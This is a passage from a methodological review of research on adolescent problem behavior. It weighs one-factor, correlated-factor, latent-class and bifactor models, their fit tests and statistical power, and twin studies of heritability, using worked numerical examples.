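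Such a map is a poor test of the syndrome, because behaviors that depend on one common factor can still need several dimensions. Suppose four behaviors depend on one common factor and share nothing else, two with loadings of .9 and two with loadings of .3. The two with high loadings correlate at .81 and lie close together. The two with low loadings correlate at only .09, so the map puts them far apart, and no arrangement on a single line can show all the distances correctly. The survey also covered health risks, where Jessor himself had found only modest correlations.

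Reitz and colleagues asked whether rule-breaking and emotional distress belong to one pattern. They gave a questionnaire to 650 Dutch eighth-graders, and 563 of them answered it again a year later. Four scales measured externalizing (outward-directed) problems: delinquency, aggression, trouble at school and disobedience to parents. Three others measured internalizing (inward-directed) problems: anxiety and depression, withdrawal, and physical complaints such as tiredness.

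Among the boys in the first year, the externalizing scales correlated with one another at .50 to .61, but with the internalizing scales at only .12 to .34. A single factor for all seven scales fit badly. A correct model should have a chi-square close to its degrees of freedom, the number of ways the data can contradict it. The one-factor model had a chi-square of 631 with 14 degrees of freedom, and a model with two correlated factors had 96 with 13.

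Reitz and colleagues preferred a third model, with a general factor above the two narrower ones, which had a chi-square of 12 with 11 degrees of freedom. But the general factor cannot have caused the improvement in fit. It only rewrites the single correlation between the two factors as the product of two loadings, which can't reproduce the seven scales any better than the correlation did. The improvement must come from something else that the third model left free to vary. The study is good evidence for two correlated factors, but it doesn't show whether a general factor lies above them.

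The failure of the one-factor model in this study does little to undermine Jessor's view, because he defined problem behavior as behavior that society disapproves of and did not include sadness or stomachaches. The four rule-breaking scales correlated about as strongly as his view implies. Reitz and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ingersoll and Orr, in which substance use, sexual behavior and delinquency formed one factor, and loneliness, tension and sadness formed another. In both studies the division was between conduct and mood. To support the view that there are separate kinds of problem behavior, researchers must find a division within conduct. White and colleagues found one among their middle-school students, though they also kept a general factor.

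### Young people who specialize

If drug use and delinquency are separate, some teenagers should be heavily involved in one but not the other. One longitudinal project looked for such people. The researchers recruited 1,380 young people through a random telephone survey and questioned them three times, three years apart, starting between 1979 and 1981, when they were 12, 15 or 18. They found that delinquency and drug use were two distinct dimensions. They divided the participants into four groups by their cumulative levels of each over nine years: high in both, high in drug use only, high in delinquency only, and low in both. Those high in both had significantly more mental health problems than everyone else. The researchers concluded that different people may specialize in different forms of deviance.

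Specialists of this kind can appear in the data even if they are not a distinct type of person. If drug use and delinquency correlate at .6 and follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, splitting each at its midpoint puts about 30 percent of people in the two mixed groups, high on one and low on the other. Using totals from nine years helps, because an odd answer in one survey matters less. But a single scale of deviance could also explain why the group high in both had the most mental health problems, since its members were the most deviant overall.

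Latent class analysis avoids arbitrary cutoffs. It looks for a small number of types of people within which the behaviors are unrelated, so that differences between types account for all the correlation in the sample. Blatt-Eisengart's (2009) dissertation, *Sex Differences in the Manifestation of Adolescent Problem Behaviors*, applied the method to a nationally representative survey of American adolescents. The measures included violent and nonviolent crime, alcohol and drug use, risky sexual activity, and status offenses (acts such as running away that are offenses only for minors).

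Five classes described the data best. One was high on problem behaviors in general, one was low, and the other three were each high on only crime, only substance use or only risky sex. A strict one-factor view does not easily explain these three classes, because under that view teenagers unconventional enough to take sexual risks should also drink and steal more than others. The study is also one of the few in this debate to measure sexual behavior in a sample from outside Colorado.

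Boys were more likely than girls to be in the high, crime and risky-sex classes, while girls were more likely to be in the substance-use and low classes. Blatt-Eisengart had expected such differences because in the Christchurch Health and Development Study in New Zealand, the same four classes described both sexes, but boys tended toward lawbreaking and girls toward early sex and alcohol problems. A single factor cannot easily explain why girls have fewer problems of one kind and more of another, though it could explain why they have fewer of every kind.

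### What a small group does to a correlation

In the Christchurch study, about 85 percent of the 739 fifteen-year-olds had no problems and about 3 percent had several. Figures like these suggest a different criticism, that the syndrome may describe a few teenagers very well but not apply to most of them.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adolescents, stealing and smoking marijuana are unrelated among 970 of them. One in ten of the 970 steals, one in ten smokes marijuana, and about ten people do both by chance. The other 30 all do both. The two behaviors correlate at .21 across the whole group, although the correlation is zero among the 970.

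The general rule for two groups, when the behaviors are unrelated within each, is

r(1,2) = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where p is the small group's share of the sample and d is the difference between the two groups' averages on a behavior, in standard deviations. In the example, p(1 − p) is .029 and both differences are 2.7, which gives .21. The formula has the same form as Donovan and Jessor's λ₁ × λ₂, with a loading equal to √(p(1 − p)) × d. Their test would therefore find a single factor in this population, and the fit would be perfect, even though nearly everyone in it shows no syndrome. More classes correspond to more factors in the same way, so that four classes can imitate three factors.

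Recent Swedish data show how large the effect can be. *Latent classes of substance use and delinquency in a Swedish national sample* (Björklund, Sivertsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 4,013 people aged 17 and 18 about their drinking, drug use and crime. It finds four classes among the 3,821 who gave complete answers. The table gives each class's average in standard deviations above or below the whole-sample average.

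| Class | Share of sample | Alcohol | Cannabis | Other drugs | Theft | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low/abstainers | 74.8% | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Alcohol only | 22.2% | 1.28 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Polydrug use and crime | 2.15% | 1.20 | 5.62 | 3.69 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| High crime | 0.84% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 5.71 | 8.34 | 2.78 |

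Only the two smallest classes, 114 people together, were above average on all six measures. A class's contribution to the correlation between two behaviors is its share of the sample multiplied by its averages on both. For theft and property crime (vandalism and arson), the high-crime class contributes .0084 × 5.71 × 8.34, or .40. The observed correlation was .60, so the 32 people in that class account for about two-thirds of it. The link between cannabis and theft is closer to what Jessor had in mind. The class averages imply a correlation of about .23, of which the two smallest classes contribute .20.

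This is a serious warning against reading a correlation as a fact about teenagers in general, but it has limits. The 32 people in the high-crime class also account for much of the variation in theft and property crime, so removing them would shrink that variation along with the overlap and leave a correlation of roughly .35. Most of the remaining correlation comes from links within the classes, which the method assumes do not exist. Drinking is also different, because the class averages imply a correlation of .21 between alcohol and theft, about 60 percent of which comes from the contrast between the two large classes, the abstainers and the drinkers.

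A group of 3 percent of students also cannot explain the whole gap in sexual experience between marijuana users and non-users in Colorado. It could do so only if marijuana users made up no more than about 6 percent of the students, and marijuana use was far more common than that in American high schools of the 1970s. The small-group argument works better for serious crime and heavy drug use, which are rare, than for the drinking, marijuana use and early sex that first interested the Jessors.

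Samples from clinics and courts make the small group look larger than it is. Reitz and colleagues cite Berkson's bias, which arises because people with two disorders are more likely to need treatment than people with one and so are overrepresented among patients. A psychiatrist who sees only referred teenagers may therefore see the syndrome as the normal form of misbehavior.

### Types or degrees

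Supporters of a single factor can argue that the class studies are consistent with their view. If a researcher ran a latent class analysis on the height, arm length and shoe size of several thousand adults, it would probably return a small class, a medium class and a large class, though no one believes that people come in three kinds. The method will find classes in any set of measures that vary together. A single dimension of unconventionality would therefore also produce classes that run from low to high on every behavior.

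Some results do look like this. Björklund and colleagues describe an Australian study of 548 students aged 12 to 17 that found three classes. The best-adjusted class drank but showed little other problem behavior, and the two more delinquent classes also used illicit drugs. These classes are at least roughly ordered by severity, so they give no reason to think that adolescents differ in type rather than in degree.

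The order of the classes provides a test. If the classes are only slices of one dimension, a class that is higher on one behavior should be higher on all of them. The Swedish classes fail this test by a wide margin. The polydrug class was 5.62 standard deviations above average on cannabis and 0.72 on property crime, while the high-crime class was 0.86 above average on cannabis and 8.34 on property crime. The drinkers had the highest alcohol scores of all and hardly any crime. (The differences in drinking among the top three classes are small, so the contrast in cannabis and property crime is the better evidence.)

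Sullivan, Childs and O'Connell (2010), in *Adolescent Risk Behavior Subgroups*, found the same branching among 2,549 American high-school students. Of their four classes, one abstained, one experimented, and two had higher levels of risky behavior but somewhat different patterns. In both countries, a single dimension describes the difference between abstaining and mild involvement reasonably well, but it fails to describe the differences among heavily involved adolescents.

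This rules out a dimension that explains everything, but not a general tendency. The Swedish specialists were well above average in each other's specialties. Members of the high-crime class scored 2.35 standard deviations above average on drugs other than cannabis, and the polydrug class scored 1.29 above average on theft. If drug use and crime were wholly separate, people selected for one should be about average in the other. A general tendency combined with large specific parts, as Osgood and colleagues proposed, would produce both the specialization and the overlap.

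The evidence for the classes is also weaker than their names suggest. Most teenagers never vandalize anything and a few do it often, so the scores have a long tail. A method that models a distribution as a mixture of clusters will tend to put a tiny cluster far out in such a tail, whether or not the people there differ in kind from the rest. The number of classes, four, is doubtful too. Adding a class can never lower the best achievable likelihood, because a five-class model can copy a four-class one by splitting a class in two. Yet the five-class model that Björklund and colleagues report had a lower likelihood than the four-class model. The estimation must have stopped at a poor solution, so the comparison does not show that four classes are better than five.

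In a preliminary analysis, Sullivan and colleagues directly compared types with dimensions. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit to the data against its complexity, with lower scores being better. The four-class model scored 42,873, much better than the three-factor model's 43,687. A hybrid model that sorts people into classes but also lets them differ by degree did better still, at 42,564. The Swedish data also suggest differences of degree within classes, since theft and property crime remained related there.

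If the types are real, they should also have different causes. Björklund and colleagues had questioned the same people two years earlier, at 15 and 16. Students who had skipped school at that age had nearly three times the odds of being in the polydrug class rather than the low class. Truancy did not predict membership in the high-crime class, but earlier conduct problems and distrust of society's institutions did. However, Björklund and colleagues removed predictors one at a time until only significant ones were left, which could easily have dropped a real effect in a class of 32 people. They also compared each class only with the low class, not the polydrug and high-crime classes with each other. Weak parental support predicted membership in both the polydrug and high-crime classes, as a shared cause would.

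Björklund and colleagues suggest concentrating help on the roughly 3 percent with extensive drug use and crime, though they warn that singling teenagers out may stigmatize them. A supporter of the single-dimension view could give the same advice but choose the 3 percent with the highest total scores. In the Swedish sample, this would put heavy cannabis users and habitual vandals into one program, and help with drug use would do little for many of the vandals.

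## Whether factor models can tell these views apart

All three views rely on tests of fit. Such a test can favor one view over another only if the sample is large enough to detect a wrong model and the rival models imply different correlations. One of these conditions often fails.

### What a hundred people can show

Suppose that drug use and delinquency are separate factors that correlate .8, and that each has its own three behaviors with loadings of .7. Two behaviors from the same factor then correlate .7 × .7 = .49, and two from different factors correlate .7 × .8 × .7 = .39. The best-fitting one-factor model predicts a correlation of about .43 for every pair, which is .06 too low for pairs from the same factor and .04 too high for pairs from different factors.

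The standard error of a correlation of this size is about .08 with 100 people, so sampling error alone produces discrepancies as large as these. With 2,000 people it is about .02, and the discrepancies are large relative to sampling error.

The chi-square test combines all 15 correlations, so it detects a wrong model better than checking each correlation separately. Jak, Jorgensen and colleagues (2020), in *Analytical power calculations for structural equation modeling*, explain how to calculate its chance of doing so. They fit the wrong model to the exact population correlations and multiply the remaining discrepancy by the number of people to find how much the model's error adds to the expected chi-square. Here the discrepancy is .090, so with 100 people the model's error adds 9 to the 9 expected from sampling error (the model has 9 degrees of freedom). The total of 18 is slightly above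 the rejection cutoff of 16.9, and the test rejects the one-factor model in about 51 percent of such samples. With 2,000 people it does so practically every time.

Study I of 1985 had four behaviors, so its model had only 2 degrees of freedom. If the example has two behaviors in each family instead of three, a sample of 100 rejects the one-factor model only about 38 percent of the time, and it takes about 265 people to raise this to 80 percent. A single pass in a group of 102 young men is therefore what one would usually see whether there was one factor or two. Several passes in a row are better evidence. With a 38 percent chance of rejection in each of the eight analyses of Study I, the chance of at most one rejection would be about 13 percent, if one treats the analyses as independent. (They weren't quite, because the same people answered in both years.)

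Donovan and Jessor used small subsamples of the 1978 survey to avoid rejecting a good model over trivial discrepancies. Their concern is sound because, as Jak and colleagues point out, the hypothesis of exact fit is always false in practice. In *Measuring Model Fit*, Kenny (2024) estimates that the chi-square test is a reasonable measure of fit with about 75 to 200 people but is almost always significant with 400 or more. The 1978 subsamples fall within the 75 to 200 range.

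But a small sample makes important discrepancies harder to detect, as well as trivial ones. Using everyone and reporting the size of the misfit would have been more informative, and researchers now do this routinely with indices that depend much less on sample size.

Even these indices leave room for judgment. In the six-behavior example, the RMSEA, a common index that divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom and takes the square root, is .10, and researchers usually call a model's fit poor above that point. The SRMR, which is roughly the typical gap between an observed and a predicted correlation, is .04, and values under .08 usually count as good. Kenny also argues against calculating the RMSEA for models with very few degrees of freedom, like those of 1985, because sampling error can make it large even when nothing is wrong with the model.

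The difference between one factor and two factors that correlate .8 matters more for some purposes than for others. A teacher who wants to know whether a student who drinks is also likely to steal loses very little by treating drug use and delinquency as one factor. The difference matters more to someone designing a drug program, because 36 percent of the variance in the drug-use factor is not shared with the delinquency factor.

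### Which behaviors go into the test

A larger sample would not have helped at all with one of the main contrasts in the 1985 data, the one between drug use and delinquency. In Studies II and III, deviance was a single score next to three or four measures of substance use. Suppose that drug use and delinquency are separate factors that correlate only .5, and that the deviance score has a loading of .7 on delinquency. Its correlation with any drug measure is then

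r = λ × .5 × .7 = λ × .35

where λ is the drug measure's loading. This is exactly the pattern that a single factor requires, with deviance loading .35 on it. The one-factor model fits perfectly, with a hundred people or a million, although the data come from two factors. The second factor's only trace is deviance's low loading, and a behavior can have a low loading for many other reasons.

A test of fit can detect a second factor only if that factor has at least two measures of its own. The 16 passes in Studies II and III are therefore evidence that the kinds of substance use belong together, but almost no evidence about whether delinquency belongs with them. Study I could test this slightly better because it had two measures of substance use, one of sexual behavior and one of deviance. But if those were three factors that all correlated .8, a one-factor model would still reproduce each of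 the six correlations among the four measures to within about .04.

The choice of questions can also produce separate factors. If the survey in the last example had included three questions about drugs and three about stealing, the same teenagers would have shown two factors. If it had included separate questions about beer, wine and spirits, they might well have shown a factor for drinking. Young people who can buy one kind of alcohol can usually buy the others, so the three answers would be correlated for a reason that has little to do with conventional values. A study that finds a drug factor may therefore have found it because its survey included many questions about drugs. This concern applies to much of the evidence for separate kinds of problem behavior, just as the concern about the single deviance score applies to much of the evidence for one syndrome.

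General factors also change with the measures used to estimate them. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*, describe how another team tested the general factor that many psychiatric researchers think underlies all mental disorders. The team removed each of 15 measures from the general factor in turn and re-estimated the model. The resulting general factors agreed poorly with one another. A factor that represented something real and broad should change little when one measure is removed. Nobody seems to have run this test on the classic problem-behavior data, and the 1985 studies had too few measures for it.

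### A factor above three others

Le Blanc and Bouthillier, McGee and Newcomb, and White and colleagues all placed a second-order factor above several narrower ones. White and colleagues had three narrower factors, and with three, a second-order model fits exactly as well as a model in which the factors are simply correlated.

Call the narrower factors A, B and C. The correlated-factors model estimates three correlations. The second-order model replaces them with three loadings on the general factor, and requires that

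r(A,B) = g(A) × g(B)
r(A,C) = g(A) × g(C)
r(B,C) = g(B) × g(C)

These are three equations with three unknowns, and they have a solution:

g(A) = √( r(A,B) × r(A,C) / r(B,C) )

If aggression, drug use and delinquency correlate .56, .48 and .42, for example, the loadings are .8, .7 and .6, and multiplying them in pairs gives back the three correlations exactly. The two models have the same degrees of freedom and the same fit, as *SEM model testing with identical goodness of fits*, an exchange on a mailing list for users of the statistical program R, explains. (There is an exception. Correlations of .7, .7 and .3 would need a loading of 1.28, which is impossible for a standardized factor, so in such a case the second-order model fails. Correlations among kinds of problem behavior are rarely that uneven.)

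With four narrower factors, the second-order model must reproduce six correlations with four loadings, so it can fail in the same two ways as Donovan and Jessor's model of four behaviors. Replication Index's *A Tutorial on Hierarchical Factor Analysis* (2022) works through an example of such a failure. One higher factor could not reproduce six correlations among narrower factors until the analyst added two more links. The model then had as many parameters as correlations to explain, so it no longer summarized them.

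Le Blanc and Bouthillier put general deviance above four broad forms of deviance, so their general factor could have failed to fit the data. Their result is therefore somewhat better evidence for a general factor than White and colleagues' result, although White's team studied more than four times as many young people. Osgood and colleagues' general factor could also have failed, because its five loadings had to account for ten correlations at each wave.

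### Why bifactor models usually win

Javakhishvili and colleagues fitted a bifactor model to their Georgian survey. In this kind of model, the general factor acts on each behavior directly rather than through a narrower factor. All the factors are uncorrelated, so two behaviors from different families correlate only through the general factor, while two from the same family also share a specific factor.

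This model can exactly reproduce the correlations in the example of two separate factors, which had no general factor. If each behavior loads about .63 on a general factor and about .31 on the specific factor for its family, behaviors from different families correlate about .39 (.63 × .63), and behaviors from the same family correlate about .49 (.39 + .31 × .31).

The general factor in this model explains 39 percent of each behavior's variance and the specific factor 10 percent. A researcher would report that the general factor was four times as important, but this ratio only restates the correlation of .8, since .8 is four times the remaining .2. Javakhishvili and colleagues found that the general factor explained far more than the specific ones, which likewise means that the narrower kinds of behavior were highly correlated. This finding about Georgian adolescents is evidence against any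 view that the kinds are nearly independent, but it is consistent with the view that there are several highly correlated kinds.

The bifactor model is also more flexible than the others. A second-order model requires the ratio of general to specific influence to be the same for every behavior in a family, and a bifactor model drops this requirement. The bifactor model can therefore never fit worse than the second-order model, and researchers have debated how much of its success comes from this flexibility.

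Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, tested how readily factor models fit data with no particular structure. They generated 10,000 random tables of correlations among 16 variables and fitted several models to each. A bifactor model with three specific factors met their threshold for fit on 41.7 percent of the tables, while one with five specific factors and the same number of free parameters did so on 29.6 percent. The number of parameters therefore doesn't fully measure a model's flexibility, although the usual fit indices use it to penalize complex models.

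Their experiment is a limited guide to surveys of teenagers. Its loose threshold allowed a discrepancy of up to 4, more than forty times the one in the six-behavior example, although their tables were also much larger. The random tables also included negative correlations, which are very rare among problem behaviors. Bader and Moshagen (2025), in *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, had analyzed three million random tables and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the bifactor model's advantage comes from its extra parameters, so an index that adjusts for them, such as the RMSEA, allows a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues reply that Bader and Moshagen never compared models with equal numbers of parameters, the comparison that would show a difference in flexibility.

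Simulations built to resemble real studies are more useful. *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (Morgan and colleagues, 2015) drew 1,000 samples from each of several known structures. When the data came only from correlated factors, the correct model was among the best-fitting on three common indices in at least 99 percent of samples of 800 people. When the data came from a second-order structure, the bifactor model tended to score better than the correct one.

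Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, also started from three correlated factors, but added the kind of irregularity that real data contain, such as one measure that depends on two factors or two measures that are related beyond what the factors explain. More often than not, the fit indices then failed to identify the correlated-factors model. The bifactor model can fit a small irregularity with its additional loadings, while the correlated-factors model has no parameters for it. Surveys of problem behavior contain many such irregularities, including the link that Osgood and colleagues found between marijuana and later use of other drugs.

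The same team reviewed 56 published comparisons of the two models in research on mental disorders, and the bifactor model fit better in 95 percent of them. The simulations suggest that this would happen whether or not a general factor exists. Pocuca and colleagues' preference for a bifactor model of adolescents' mental health symptoms is therefore weak evidence for a general cause.

### Rare acts and willing confessors

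Most problem behaviors are rare, or a few students engage in them far more than the rest, and this distorts correlations. Suppose that half of all students drink and 5 percent vandalize property. Even if every vandal drank, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers could not exceed .23. Two behaviors that each involve 5 percent of students could correlate as highly as 1. Rare behaviors therefore tend to correlate more with one another than with common ones, and can form their own factor even if a single tendency underlies all the behaviors. This may account for some of the separation between drinking and serious crime.

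Long tails also inflate the chi-square value, as Kenny notes, so the test rejects true models too often. Donovan and Jessor used skewed raw counts of up to 99 for drunkenness and marijuana use, which makes their models' passes on this test in 1985 a little more impressive.

A shared questionnaire has the opposite effect, because a habit of admitting or denying things raises all the correlations. Suppose that willingness to admit misconduct accounts for a quarter of the variance in every answer. It then adds .25 to every correlation. Subtracting this in the six-behavior example lowers the correlations between behaviors from .49 and .39 to .24 and .14, and the correlation between the two factors from .8 to .59. The model's fit would not reveal this, because models with and without the reporting habit imply the same correlations. Only a measure from another source, such as the urine tests that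 Dembo and colleagues used, can reveal it.

Question wording can also create divisions. If all the drug questions ask about the past six months and all the delinquency questions ask about the past year, students who misjudge one of the periods will misjudge it on every question in that group. The shared errors look like a specific factor for drugs and another for delinquency.

### Correlations without a common cause

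A general factor can fit perfectly even if no general cause exists. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about intelligence tests, whose correlations other psychologists had taken as proof of a general mental ability.

Applied to problem behavior, his argument runs like this. Suppose that a thousand small and independent influences bear on what teenagers do: a shop that doesn't check ages, a quick temper, an empty house after school, a cousin with a car. Each behavior responds to some of them, picked at random. If drinking responds to a share p₁ of the influences and theft to a share p₂, the two will have about p₁ × p₂ of the thousand in common, and their correlation will be

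r(1,2) = √p₁ × √p₂

This has the form λ₁ × λ₂ again, with each loading equal to the square root of the behavior's share. If each behavior responds to 49 percent of the influences, the behaviors will all correlate at about .49, and a one-factor model with loadings of .7 will fit almost perfectly. Yet only about 14 of the thousand influences will affect all of six such behaviors. The factor measures how many of the influences a person has met with and doesn't correspond to any single cause.

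Behaviors can also produce a factor by affecting one another. Suppose that six behaviors have entirely separate causes, but that an increase of one standard deviation in any of them directly raises each of the others by about .11. Once these effects have fed back, every pair correlates at .43, and one factor with loadings of .66 fits the correlations exactly. Effects this small would be easy to miss in a study of any two behaviors. The results of Osgood and colleagues are evidence only against effects that take years.

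Each of the following arrangements produces exactly the correlations of the six-behavior example, .49 within a family and .39 between families:

| What lies behind the answers | Values that give .49 and .39 |
|---|---|
| Two correlated factors | Loadings of .7, factors correlating .8 |
| A general factor and two specific ones | Loadings of .63 and .31 |
| Two correlated factors and a willingness to admit misconduct | Loadings of .49 and .5, factors correlating .59 |
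| Many small separate causes | No cause affects more than four of the six behaviors |
| Direct effects of each behavior on the others | Effects of .15 within a family and .08 between families |

In the fourth arrangement, each behavior has 1,000 equal causes. It shares 196 of them with both other members of its family, 648 with two behaviors, at least one of them from the other family, and 156 with one behavior from its own family and two from the other. Two behaviors then share 490 causes if they belong to the same family and 392 if they don't, which gives correlations of .49 and .39.

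A single survey of the six behaviors cannot distinguish these five arrangements, however large the sample, because each could fit the data perfectly.

### Questions of fact and questions of description

Better surveys can settle some factual questions in the dispute. A survey that asks a few thousand students several questions about drug use and several about delinquency can show whether the correlation between the two is nearer .3 or .9. Surveys can also test whether a single general factor still accounts for the correlations among four or more narrower factors. Estimating how much of the variation in each behavior is both stable over time and specific to that behavior takes three waves of data.

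Other parts of the dispute concern description. A model with three correlated factors and a model with a general factor above three narrower ones describe the same correlations equally well. A researcher may prefer the general factor because one score is easier to use, or the three factors because schools run separate programs for drugs and for fighting, and both choices can be right. The choice between correlated factors and a bifactor model is also mostly a matter of description, unless the bifactor model's general loadings depart clearly from the proportions that a second-order model requires. Even then, a few irregular questions may be responsible.

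Model fit cannot show whether the behaviors have a common cause, although that is a question of fact. The arrangements in the table predict different results if only one behavior were changed directly. Suppose a town cut its teenagers' drinking by one standard deviation without making them any more conventional. If the behaviors act on one another as in the last row, the two behaviors in the same family as drinking would fall by about .23 of a standard deviation and the three in the other family by about .16. If a general factor produces the correlations, the other five behaviors would not change.

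## What causes the behaviors to go together

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the correlations among problem behaviors. Jessor attributes them to unconventionality, both in young people and in their surroundings. Behavioral geneticists, who compare relatives to separate genetic effects from those of upbringing, suspect an inherited disposition, usually poor impulse control. Others point to circumstances that make several of the behaviors easy at once, such as a group of older friends or the unchaperoned party that Donovan and Jessor described. Finally, one behavior may lead to another, as when a drunk teenager breaks a window.

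All four explanations can be true together. An impulsive boy may fall in with friends who drink, start drinking with them, and steal when drunk. Researchers cannot separate the explanations with a single survey, so they have followed teenagers over time, compared identical with fraternal twins, and run programs meant to change several behaviors at once.

### Predicting a behavior and explaining a link

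Having friends who use drugs could predict both drinking and theft without being the main reason the two go together. Busseri, Willoughby and Chalmers (2007), in *A Rationale and Method for Examining Reasons for Linkages*, separate predictive factors, which explain differences in a behavior, from "linkage factors", which explain why behaviors are related. They argue that researchers had proposed many reasons for the links without testing any of them directly.

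An influence can explain much of one behavior but little of its link with another. If an influence correlates r₁ with one behavior and r₂ with another, holding it constant removes r₁ × r₂ from their standardized covariance. Suppose drinking and theft correlate .36. An influence that correlates .5 with drinking and .1 with theft explains 25 percent of the variance in drinking but only .05 of the .36. An influence that correlates .4 with both explains 16 percent of the variance in drinking but .16 of the .36, or nearly half of the link.

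Disinhibition, the geneticists' term for trouble holding back impulses, predicts the behaviors better than it explains why they occur together. The longitudinal twin study *Associations between polygenic risk of substance use and use disorder* (2023) found that twins who were more disinhibited at age 11 later used more alcohol, cannabis and nicotine. The researchers measured disinhibition before the twins began using these substances, so the substances cannot have caused it. But the standardized effects were only .13, .16 and .26. Multiplying each pair of effects gives the correlation that disinhibition would produce between two substances, which is only about .02 to .04. The correlations among substances in the 1978 national survey were mostly ten times as large. A single measurement at age 11 surely understates the effect of a lasting disposition, but even if only half of the variance in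 the measure reflected that disposition, correcting for this would only double the products.

Donovan and Jessor's index of conventionality loaded strongly on the common factor, but an index with a loading of .7 accounts for only about half (.7²) of each correlation among the behaviors. The other half could come from unconventionality that the index measures badly, or from something else.

### One behavior leading to another

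Allen, Leadbeater and Aber (1994), in *The development of problem behavior syndromes in at-risk adolescents*, examined several of these explanations in one group of 216 young people aged 15 to 18, all in service programs for at-risk adolescents. They assessed the group twice, 6 to 12 months apart, and measured delinquency, unprotected intercourse, and soft and hard drug use.

Allen and colleagues found that teenagers who began with negative expectations of social encounters were more likely to engage in several of the behaviors later. Such expectations differ somewhat from unconventionality, since a teenager can hold conventional values and still expect other people to react badly. Alcohol and marijuana use also predicted increases in several of the other behaviors, and each behavior had important characteristics of its own. They concluded that the behaviors go together through multiple pathways,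 which is probably the safest reading of the whole literature on causes.

The second result from Allen's team seems to conflict with that of Osgood and colleagues, who found that only one of twenty effects between behaviors was significant. Both results can be right, because Allen's team waited only months between assessments and could detect faster effects. Alternatively, drinking and marijuana use may simply be early signs of trouble. Teenagers usually try alcohol before hard drugs, so if one underlying tendency caused both, drinking would predict later hard-drug use without causing it.

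McGue and Iacono (2005), in *The Association of Early Adolescent Problem Behavior With Adult Psychopathology*, studied 1,252 twins in Minnesota from adolescence into adulthood. At age 17, the twins reported whether and when they had first smoked, drunk alcohol without permission, used illicit drugs, had intercourse, or been in trouble with the police. Clinical interviews at 17 and 20 covered nicotine dependence, alcohol and drug disorders, antisocial personality disorder and depression.

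All five early behaviors loaded on one factor, at .63 to .93. They included intercourse, so this sample adds evidence from outside Colorado that early sex belongs with the other behaviors. The adult disorders, excluding depression, loaded on a second factor that correlated .75 with the first. McGue and Iacono then tested whether particular early behaviors were linked to the matching adult disorders beyond what the two factors explained. Only two such links remained significant, one between early smoking and nicotine dependence and the other between police trouble and antisocial personality disorder. Early drinking predicted alcohol disorders only about as well as the general factors implied.

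This is good evidence that the risk is general, but, as McGue and Iacono acknowledged, it does not show whether early problem behavior harms development or merely reflects a disposition that was already there. They treated the twins as separate individuals, so this analysis gives no estimate of heritability.

### What twins can show

Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, while twins of both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If a² is the share of variance due to genes and c² the share due to the environment that twins have in common, then the correlations between twins should be roughly

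r(identical) = a² + c²
r(fraternal) = ½a² + c²

which gives a² = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal)). Whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error, counts as environment that the twins do not share.

Young, Stallings and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Behavioral Disinhibition*, used this design on 172 identical and 162 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 18 in Colorado. They measured symptoms of conduct disorder (persistent aggression, theft and rule-breaking), symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), novelty seeking, and the number of substances each twin had used more than five times. The correlations for conduct symptoms were .35 for identical pairs and .17 for fraternal pairs, which suggests genetic influence and almost no effect of a shared home. The correlations for substance experimentation were .69 and .61. The formula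 attributes about 16 percent of the variance in experimentation to genes and about 53 percent to the shared environment.

Twin studies can also separate the genetic and environmental sources of the link between two behaviors. Researchers correlate one twin's conduct symptoms with the other twin's substance use. If genes alone produced the link, this correlation would be about twice as high in identical pairs as in fraternal pairs. In Young's data it averaged about .33 for identical pairs and .35 for fraternal pairs. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the link between conduct problems and trying drugs comes mostly from the environment twins share.

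Young and colleagues estimated a larger genetic contribution when they fitted a model to all four measures. The model has one common factor, which they called behavioral disinhibition and estimated to be 84 percent heritable (confidence interval 70 to 96 percent). This is far higher than the heritability of any single measure, partly because a common factor leaves out the errors specific to each measure.

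But the factor explains only some of what the teenagers did:

| Measure | Share explained by the common factor | Share due to genes through the factor | Share due to other shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD symptoms | 46% | 39% | none estimated |
| Conduct symptoms | 22% | 18% | 6% |
| Novelty seeking | 22% | 18% | none estimated |
| Substance experimentation | 16% | 13% | 51% |

In this sample, the inherited factor accounts for 13 percent of the differences in substance experimentation, so the 84 percent does not mean that teenagers mostly inherit a tendency to take drugs. The environment that twins share accounts for about four times as much, and Young and colleagues suggest that peers, neighborhood or poor parental monitoring may be responsible. Multiplying the loadings shows that the common factor contributes √(.22 × .16) = .19 to the correlation between conduct symptoms and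 substance experimentation. If the same circumstances affect both behaviors, the shared environment contributes about .17, roughly as much as the inherited disposition.

In *The Association of Early Adolescent Problem Behavior and Adult Psychopathology*, McGue, Iacono and Krueger (2006) counted how many of the five early behaviors each of 1,080 twins from the Minnesota project reported before age 15. This count was only about 20 percent heritable, while the factor behind the adult disorders was about 75 percent heritable. The count and the factor correlated about .60, which they attributed mainly to genes that affect both.

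Their estimates also bear on whether early problem behavior directly causes the adult disorders. If that were the only link between the two, genes would account for the same share of the link as of early behavior, about 20 percent, or a little more after allowing for error in the count. Genes account for most of the link, so direct causation cannot be the whole explanation. With heritabilities of .20 and .75, though, genes can contribute at most √(.20 × .75) = .39 of the .60 correlation, even if exactly the same genes affect both, so at least a third of the link must come from the environment.

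The 84 and 20 percent figures conflict less than they seem to. Young's figure covers only what four measures have in common, a factor that depends most on ADHD symptoms. McGue's is for a simple count of things teenagers had done, which also reflects causes specific to each behavior and errors of memory. Jessor's own list of behaviors is much closer to McGue's count.

### What a heritable common factor does not show

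A heritable factor need not be a single cause. Two tests bear on this, one statistical and one genetic.

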